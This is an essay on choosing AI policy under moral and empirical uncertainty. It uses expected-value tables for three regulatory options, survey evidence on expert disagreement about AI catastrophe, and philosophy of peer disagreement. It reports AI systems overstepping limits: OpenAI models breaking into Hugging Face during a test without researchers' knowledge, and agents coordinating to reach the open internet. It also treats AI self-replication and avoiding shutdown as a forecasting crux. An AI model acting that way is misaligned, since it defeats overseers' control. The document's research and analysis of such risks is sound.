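# Moral uncertainty and expert disagreement about AI risk: how to decide and act

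## The decision, and the kinds of uncertainty in it

Decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) and moral philosophy both deal with decision-making under uncertainty, that is, how to choose when the results of a choice, or the standards for judging them, are in doubt. Both are in serious doubt for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and people also disagree about which dangers are acceptable for which benefits. Governments, companies and individuals have to act before either disagreement ends.

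Suppose a national regulator has legal power over frontier AI, the most capable systems being built, and can choose among three policies. Under *Proceed*, companies keep building without new limits. Under *Staged*, they build in steps, with tests at each step, and the regulator can stop the work. Under *Pause*, all frontier training stops for a fixed period. Real governments have begun to intervene in similar ways. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of experts and forecasters, the US government issued an export-control directive on June 12, 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

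### Facts, values and authority

The regulator has to ask what will happen under each policy, how good or bad that would be, and who may decide on behalf of the people affected. People often mix up these questions when they argue about AI in public. An engineer may know a great deal about whether a system will stay under control but have no special authority on how much the interests of future generations count. Someone with good answers to both questions may still lack the right to impose the resulting policy.

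*Empirical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what is or will be the case. The main example here is whether people can keep advanced AI under control. A person's *credence* in a claim is their degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences can be used to score options by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket with a 1% chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5.

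*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about which basic moral principles are correct, and it would remain even if all the facts were known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know exactly what the tax would do: people alive now would be worse off, and people in the future would on balance be better off because climate change would slow down. They are still unsure whether to pass it because they do not know how to weigh one group against the other. In the case of AI, two officials might agree on a 5% chance of human extinction but differ over how bad extinction would be, because one counts only the deaths of people now living while the other also counts all the generations who would never exist. A third official might be morally uncertain, not knowing which of them is right.

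The expected-value sum needs a probability and a value for every outcome, and sometimes neither is available. The philosopher Luca Zanetti notes that people may lack the evidence to give an outcome a precise probability, or the experience to give it a definite value. *Deep uncertainty* is the condition in which nobody can justify a single set of probabilities, or a full list of the outcomes. By contrast, *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) uses roulette to illustrate an ordinary decision problem, where the possible states are the slots in which the ball can land and each bet has a known result for each slot. Nobody has such a list for the next century of AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* borrows an image from the philosopher Robert Nozick, of neolithic people trying to foresee their effects on the twenty-first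 century when they lacked the concepts even to ask the important questions.

Some definitions are broader. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes cases where the parties cannot agree on how to value the outcomes, which covers much moral disagreement. It is more useful here to separate uncertainty about values from uncertainty about probabilities, because better forecasts could reduce only the latter.

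Another question is who may decide to expose other people to a chance of harm, which is called *risk imposition*. A complete ban on it is unworkable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any criminal justice system risks imprisoning innocent people, and that a government that permits a slightly polluting technology can be nearly sure it will seriously harm someone who never agreed to it. Philosophers have therefore looked for conditions that make a risk acceptable. Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because a regulator in one country would be taking risks with people in other countries who may get little of the benefit. The people with the most power over the risk are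 also not the most vulnerable to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave AI developers and governing bodies the most responsibility and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable.

A regulator acting for others must also settle whose attitude to risk counts. Suppose a government can afford either to cut air pollution, which would lengthen the average life by six months, or to cut fatal road accidents, which would lengthen it by three. Cutting pollution does more good on average, but a cautious citizen might prefer the road programme because it guards against a rare and terrible loss. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the decision-maker should assess effects on people by those people's own attitudes to risk. Luc Bovens argues that someone deciding for another may reasonably be more cautious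 than that person would be. Under either view, officials cannot simply go by their own attitude to risk.

### The doctor with three drugs

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case that shows why we shouldn't judge a policy by whether it turned out to be the best one. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can prescribe drug A, B or C. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which.

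Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows it is not the best drug for John. The best drug is either B or C.

What Jill ought to do can depend on the facts, her evidence, or her beliefs. Given the facts, she ought to prescribe whichever drug is the perfect cure. But she doesn't know which drug that is, so she cannot act on that advice, and if she picked B and got lucky, people would still blame her for gambling with John's life. Given her evidence, she ought to prescribe A. Now suppose a trial report on her desk identifies B as the killer, and she has carelessly left it unread. A is still the right choice given her beliefs, but her evidence now supports C. A regulator that feels sure AI is safe because its staff ignored the test results is in the same position.

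Jackson's case also rules out the natural rule of thumb of choosing the option most likely to be best. Drugs B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best drug, while drug A has no chance. The rule fails because it leaves out how much is at stake if the choice goes wrong, which an expected-value calculation includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a complete cure a value of 100, a partial cure 90 and John's death -100. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (-100) = 0. Drug A has an expected value of 90, assuming for simplicity that it is sure to bring the partial cure.

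The same calculation shows when Jill should switch to B. If her probability that B is the cure were *q*, B would have an expected value of 100*q* - 100(1 - *q*), or 200*q* - 100. With these values, B beats A's 90 only if she is more than 95% sure that it is the cure.

Philosophers disagree about whether the fact-relative sense of "ought" is the only real one. Someone who thinks it is can handle simpler cases, such as a doctor who withholds a single drug because it may be dangerous. She does not know what she ought to do, so she is at least not doing something she believes to be wrong. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Zimmerman's *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* explains why he thinks Jackson's case is different. Jill *knows* that A is not the best drug, so on the fact-relative view a conscientious doctor in her position would knowingly do what she ought not to do. That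 result is awkward, but the practical disagreement is small. *Moral Decision Guides* traces cases of this type to a 1980 book by Donald Regan and reports that virtually everyone accepts that a conscientious Jill would prescribe the safe drug, including Peter Graham, a prominent defender of the fact-relative view. The evidence-relative sense is the one a person can use when deciding how to act.

The standard defence of weighing by expected value is a family of mathematical results called representation theorems. They apply to a person whose choices meet certain conditions. One is the sure-thing principle, which is that if you cannot influence an event, and you ought to choose an option both supposing that the event occurs and supposing that it does not, then you ought to choose that option. Another is continuity, which means that an option that is wrong to choose stays wrong if the probabilities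 shift by a tiny amount. Given these conditions and a few more, outcomes can be assigned numbers, called utilities, so that the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected utility. Utilities need not be proportional to money or lives, so an official who dreads large disasters can count two thousand deaths as more than twice as bad as one thousand. Some philosophers think that this adjustment does not fully account for caution, and they give up the sure-thing principle instead.

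### Three policies in numbers

The regulator's choice can be set out in a table of the kind Helgeson describes, with a row for each policy and a column for each way the world might be. Here, "hard to control" means that developers cannot reliably keep advanced systems within the limits they set. The payoffs are invented and serve only to show how different methods of choosing compare when applied to the same figures.

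| Policy | AI proves controllable | AI proves hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | -1000 |
| Staged | 80 | -250 |
| Pause | 30 | 0 |

If AI is controllable, Proceed brings the full benefit soonest, Staged loses some of it to testing and delay, and Pause loses most of it. If AI is hard to control, Proceed ends in disaster. Staged does much less damage because tests catch some of the failures. Pause avoids the disaster but brings no benefit.

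No policy is at least as good as another in both columns, so the choice depends on how likely each column is. Let *p* be the probability that AI proves hard to control. The probability that it proves controllable is then 1 - *p*, and the expected values are:

- Proceed: 100(1 - *p*) - 1000*p* = 100 - 1100*p*
- Staged: 80(1 - *p*) - 250*p* = 80 - 330*p*
- Pause: 30(1 - *p*) + 0*p* = 30 - 30*p*

Proceed and Staged are equal when 100 - 1100*p* = 80 - 330*p*, which gives *p* = 20/770, or about 2.6%. Staged and Pause are equal when 80 - 330*p* = 30 - 30*p*, which gives *p* = 50/300, or about 16.7%. Proceed therefore has the highest expected value below about 2.6%, Staged between about 2.6% and 16.7%, and Pause above that. Four values of *p* show how quickly the order changes:

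| Chance that AI is hard to control | Proceed | Staged | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 76.7 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 45 | 63.5 | 28.5 |
| 10% | -10 | 47 | 27 |
| 20% | -120 | 14 | 24 |

Staged plays the same role for the regulator as drug A does for Jill. Once the truth about AI is out, another policy will always look better than Staged: Proceed if AI was controllable, or Pause if it was not. A critic who points this out afterwards will be right about the facts, but this doesn't show whether the decision was sound. At *p* = 10%, Proceed has a 90% chance of being the best policy in hindsight, yet its expected value is 57 points below that of Staged. The parallel with Jill is limited because her drug A is safe whichever of the other two is the killer, while Staged still loses 250 if AI is hard to control. A middle course is therefore not automatically the prudent one, and at *p* = 20% Staged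 has a lower expected value than Pause.

Multiplying all six payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves both thresholds unchanged. Changing some payoffs relative to the others moves the thresholds, which is how moral uncertainty affects the decision. Suppose the regulator comes to think that it has badly undercounted future generations and makes the two losses ten times as large, at -10,000 for Proceed and -2,500 for Staged. Proceed is then best only below about 0.27%, and Pause is best above about 2%. This change of moral view affects the decision as much as a large change in the forecast would. Combining several moral views in one decision requires separate rules. The rest of the example uses the original payoffs.

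Two columns are a drastic simplification. The single figure of -1000 covers everything from a serious accident to extinction, and Helgeson warns that coarse divisions like this group very different outcomes together. The sums also use the same *p* for every policy. That is correct if "hard to control" describes the technology itself, but not if researchers would use a pause to find better methods of control.

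In return, forecasters have less to estimate with the simple table. Helgeson describes planners who start from the decision and work back to the facts that would change it. In one illustration, based on the reservoirs that supply Boston, analysts first fixed the reliability the city wanted, a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. They then worked out which combinations of warming and rainfall would push the system below that level. Climate scientists had only to judge whether the future climate would be one of those combinations. Similarly, the AI regulator needs to know only whether *p* is below 2.6%, between 2.6% and 16.7%, or above 16.7%. It doesn't need to know whether *p* is 6% or 11%, because Staged has the highest expected value at both.

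Experts disagree about the value of *p*. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The median was 0.12% in a group of sceptics and 20% in a group of worried experts. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found expert medians of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. These are not direct estimates of *p*, because AI could prove hard to control without killing nearly that many people, and people could cause a catastrophe by misusing a system that works as designed. As rough stand-ins for *p*, however, the figures fall in all three ranges. A sceptic and a worried expert could therefore accept every payoff in the table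 and the same rule for choosing, yet the sceptic would advise the regulator to proceed and the worried expert would advise it to pause.

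## How far experts disagree about AI risk, and why

The regulator's best policy depends on *p*, the chance that AI proves hard to control, and published estimates of AI risk fall on both sides of both thresholds. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the same question, and partly because researchers have asked different people about different events over different periods. Anyone using the estimates has to separate these two causes, which means checking what each study counted as a catastrophe.

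### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also questions members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurately predicting events up to two years ahead.

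In the ninth round, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe directly. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panellists answered for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert, the one in the middle when the answers stand in order of size, gave these probabilities:

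| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For 2100, changing the assumption about how fast AI advances multiplies the estimate by five. If the regulator uses these figures as *p*, that difference changes its best policy from Proceed to Staged. Two officials could trust the same panel and still recommend different policies because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

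In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before the harm grew that large.

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about those smaller disasters. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

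Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries how much harm they expected from 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms.

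On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities lead to a catastrophe in this sense if companies and governments add no new safeguards, and a 12% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. With those safeguards, the average also fell from 21% to 12% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, from 18% to 11% for the concentration of power, and from about 17% to 9% for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

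The two studies measured different things, so these percentages, though much higher, are not directly comparable with the panel's 1% by 2030. The panel's death threshold was a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold. A sufficiently expensive cyberattack would also count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, even if it killed no one. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the panel's are medians. The Delphi figures for separate risks also can't be added together, because a single disaster could fall under several categories.

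The panel's question about smaller disasters is a fairer comparison because it uses the same $100 billion threshold. The median expert gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, happens by 2031. Multiplying that by the median 62% chance of an event by 2050 gives roughly 15%, which is close to the Delphi figures. The match is loose because the panel's event could also qualify with 50 deaths, and the product of two medians is only an approximation. Still, much of the apparent gap between 1% and 21.5% seems to come from different definitions.

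Press coverage can omit the definition entirely. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a 20% chance that, within five years, AI acquires dangerous weapons capabilities or does enough harm to kill millions of people. This leaves out purely financial damage, which the experts also had to count.

### One question, many answers

A single survey, in which everyone answers the same question, gives a better measure of real disagreement. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which reached 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One version of the risk question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent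 and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median on the general risk question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. About a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 25% or more. The writer Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that about a quarter put it at 1% or less.

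The middle half of the respondents' answers ranged from 1% to 25%, although all the respondents worked in the same field and took the same survey. That range is wide enough to support any of the regulator's three policies, and better definitions would not narrow it.

The survey does not represent everyone who works on AI. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts used to compile its list.

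Some researchers who have worked at those companies have publicly given personal estimates, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes three of them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ranking the three from least to most worried would be misleading, since Irving set no date and Williams might give a much lower figure for a world with regulation.

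It is also unclear how literally to take such numbers. Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. If a researcher who says 10% means "I have no idea, and it could happen", entering 0.10 in an expected-value calculation treats the number as more precise than the researcher intended.

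### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

One way to choose between rival forecasters is to check their earlier predictions. We can partly do this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other threats. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other, and those who succeeded won money.

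The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports forecasts for all causes combined. The median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other topic. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the same event the 2026 panel considered, the medians were 12% for AI specialists and about 2% for superforecasters. Few people changed their minds. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so part of the disagreement may reflect different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

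By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on standard tests. Three were benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

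| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters gave the four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. But both groups had expected too much of other technologies. They thought that by 2024 green hydrogen would be much cheaper than it was, and that machines would be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air.

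Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual. The institute then compared forecasters' accuracy with how worried they had been about the long run. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

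Neither camp can therefore appeal to its record so far. A worried expert can point out that the sceptical superforecasters badly misjudged AI progress, and that the 2026 panel thought faster progress meant more risk. But a person may be right about test scores and wrong about whether humans will keep control of the systems that achieve them. Results on 38 questions over about three years are also weak evidence about the rest of the century.

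Forecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact. In April and May 2026, the eighth round of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts moved up by an average of 0.20 of a level and superforecasters by 0.39. AI may still be progressing faster than they expect. The panel also predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

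### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the study that produced the medians of 0.12% and 20% to test whether the two camps disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other for long enough. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI specialists who were worried about the technology, and the results came out in 2024. They defined an existential catastrophe much more narrowly than the surveys did. According to Vox, the definition required that either humanity dies out or, for at least a million years, its population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year.

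Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, the worried group's median estimate for 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not what changed their views. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

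The organisers asked both sides to look for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates as much as possible. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Sceptics said such a finding would make them more worried, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group said the absence of such a finding would reassure them, because AI would then have advanced for years without showing these abilities.

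Even this question would do little to bring the sides together. When the researchers matched sceptics with worried participants, the median gap was 22.7 percentage points, and they expected the answer to close about 1.2 of those points. Arithmetic limits what any one question can do, because a person's present credence must equal the average of their credences after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% would move to 5% after a yes. That sceptic can give a yes a probability of at most 2.4%, because 2.4% of 5% is 0.12%, and a higher probability would require a higher present credence.

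Most of the questions remain open until 2030, but events in the summer of 2026 bear on the one about METR. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article adds that, according to OpenAI and METR, hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. The sceptics had asked for this kind of real-world evidence, but a yes also requires AI to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the Greek account mentions no finding of either.

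The two groups disagreed more deeply about the more distant future. Both thought that AI would probably exceed human performance in almost all economically relevant work by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics around 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of AI causing a very bad outcome, which included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about timing, which matters a great deal to a regulator because several centuries would leave far more time to find and correct mistakes.

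The groups also started from different assumptions about what normally happens. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a long time, so a prediction of its end needs exceptional evidence. Worried participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as it was for large mammals on most continents, so the claim that humans would live safely alongside smarter machines needs exceptional evidence. Few events before 2030 would show which assumptions are better.

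### Facts, forecasts and values

All of these differences concern what will happen. People might also disagree because they value different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for both kinds of disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series with many guests from technology. They used language models to break each guest's argument about AI into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified where they conflicted. Of 9,182 pairs, 7,526 reached incompatible conclusions.

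If people disagreed about everything in proportion to how often they mentioned it, each type of premise would account for the same share of the conflicts as of the arguments. The actual shares were different. The right-hand column counts only root disagreements, those that do not depend on some other disagreement:

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
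| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun thinks that capabilities will grow gradually and that good AI systems will help to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that a system that keeps modifying itself cannot be controlled forever, and that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster.

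Speakers often leave their values unstated, and an analysis of transcripts would otherwise miss them, so the researchers had the models fill in unspoken premises. These made up 42.5% of all the value premises recorded. The researchers also point out that months of direct argument in the adversarial collaboration had led to the same conclusion. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this check did not cover the later sorting of conflicts by type.

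A more serious limit is the choice of question. LeCun and Yampolskiy were arguing about whether AI will escape control, which is a factual question, though nobody yet knows the answer. Values matter more when people ask what to give up to lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth round of LEAP, describes possible gains from rapid progress, including a ten-year increase in life expectancy. In the ninth round, the forecast risk of catastrophe by 2100 was eight percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Two people could accept both forecasts and still disagree about whether longer lives for many are worth the added risk to everyone.

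The podcast study found a different pattern when guests discussed AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements but doubted that a relationship with a machine could provide what people value in human company. In this debate, values made up 33.4% of disagreements, compared with 25.6% of premises, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

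Moral disagreement was clearer in the Delphi study when the experts had to say who should deal with each risk. Saeri and colleagues describe disputes about who is exposed to harm as largely empirical, and disputes about who is responsible as largely normative, meaning that they concern what people ought to do. For example, experts may agree that a company supplied the computing power for AI agents that together caused damage, but more data would not settle whether the company should be held responsible for the damage. That depends on how much blame belongs to those who contribute indirectly to a harm.

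### Who answers, and how the question is worded

Every estimate also depends on who chose to take part. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations to 826 people, 20% of whom completed the survey. Other participants volunteered. The researchers acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than experts in general, and that people may be particularly concerned about the risks they specialise in. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major threat. One reader of the results noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried participants came through referrals from effective altruists and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

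These examples suggest that the samples overrepresent people who are worried about AI, but selection can also favour optimists. Kestin and Soares note that people who choose a career building AI may be inclined to think its problems are solvable.

Their own survey is an extreme case of self-selection. In March 2026 Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Before the talk, the median estimate among 89 attendees was around 50% for roughly the same outcome that AI researchers had put at 5% in 2023. After the event it was around 70%. Of the ten attendees who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and eight left it unchanged, so all of the increases came from the others. Unlike the researchers in 2023, attendees were asked to assume that companies would develop AI largely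 without outside interference.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but did not cite a test. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. For the automation of every occupation, it was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year difference between such similar questions.

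The wording of a question sometimes misleads the people who report the results. In one LEAP question, panellists had to predict what the panel would later judge to have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, then corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP* after a reader objected.

Other surveys do not use probabilities, so their results are even harder to compare. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% found it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. "Plausible" could mean 5% to one researcher and 50% to another. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only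 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still name disinformation, for example, because it seems more pressing today.

Critics who want to keep such probabilities out of policy can draw on much of this evidence. A reader of Hanania's essay raises another difficulty for a regulator that does use them. Some forecasters may give a low figure because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. If the regulator then decided not to act because the figure was low, it would remove the basis for the forecast. The regulator therefore needs a separate probability for each policy. Most surveys don't collect these, although the Delphi study came close with its two scenarios. Its experts roughly halved their estimates of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI when they assumed pragmatic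 safeguards. But Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic" largely undefined, so the experts may have had quite different safeguards in mind.

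## How to turn conflicting expert estimates into a judgement

Suppose the regulator has two estimates of *p* from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median of 0.12% and the worried experts' median of 20%. The experts spent eight weeks listening to each other's arguments and hardly changed their estimates. If they were right not to change them, it is unclear why the regulator should make the obvious choice and pick a number in between. Philosophers have worked on this problem, mostly with examples much simpler than AI.

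### When an equal disagrees

Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. One works out the share in his head and gets $43, while another gets $45. The two have been equally good at this in the past. The philosopher David Christensen, who invented the example, thinks both should become much less confident in their own answer and give the two answers roughly equal credence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement notes, this does not mean believing that the share is $44. The friends may split their confidence between $43 and $45 while both knowing that $44 is wrong.

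Views of this kind are called *conciliatory*. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, describes their shared idea that when equally informed and equally skilled people disagree, a rational person may have to revise a belief, even if it correctly reflected the evidence. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a demanding version called the *equal weight view*, which requires you to give the opinion of an *epistemic peer* as much weight as your own. For Elga, a peer is someone you would have thought as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed, leaving aside your reasoning about the disputed question.

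Elga imagines that you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, call the winners of a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident, whenever you disagreed, that you saw the finish correctly. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy, which would be strong evidence that you are the better judge. But all you would have done is compare your answers with hers. Elga concludes that you were never entitled to be 70% confident rather than 50%.

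*Steadfast* views allow people to sometimes keep their opinions when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly once defended a strong version, on which a peer's mistake gives you no reason to change your opinion if you read the evidence correctly. His *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* takes a more moderate position, on which both the disagreement and the original evidence count. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some claim, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they give each other equal weight, they settle on 0.8, and on the equal weight view that credence is now reasonable for them. Kelly finds this absurd, since all they have done is compare two mistaken estimates. Defenders of equal weight reply that a competent colleague's agreement is real evidence, even when it misleads.

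Kelly also gives a case that counts against keeping your original view when others disagree. A mathematician correctly proves a conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently declares it unsound. She should become less confident even though she is right, because she can't be certain that the mistake is theirs. As more people weigh in independently, their opinions count for more relative to the original evidence.

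This dispute matters less for a regulator than for the experts. Kelly accepts that an outsider who knows only that two equally well-informed people hold credences of 0.2 and 0.8 can reasonably settle on 0.5. A regulator whose staff cannot assess the technical arguments is in much the same position. Once the staff can interpret the test results themselves, they have a reason, on Kelly's view, to rely on those results as well as on the experts' opinions.

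Conciliatory views also face the objection that they undermine themselves, because not everyone believes them. Weatherson (2013) raises this objection against the equal weight view in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Suppose a philosopher is 90% confident in the equal weight view and meets a peer who is 10% confident. By the view's own rule, she should drop to 50%, and a few more dissenters would take her well below that.

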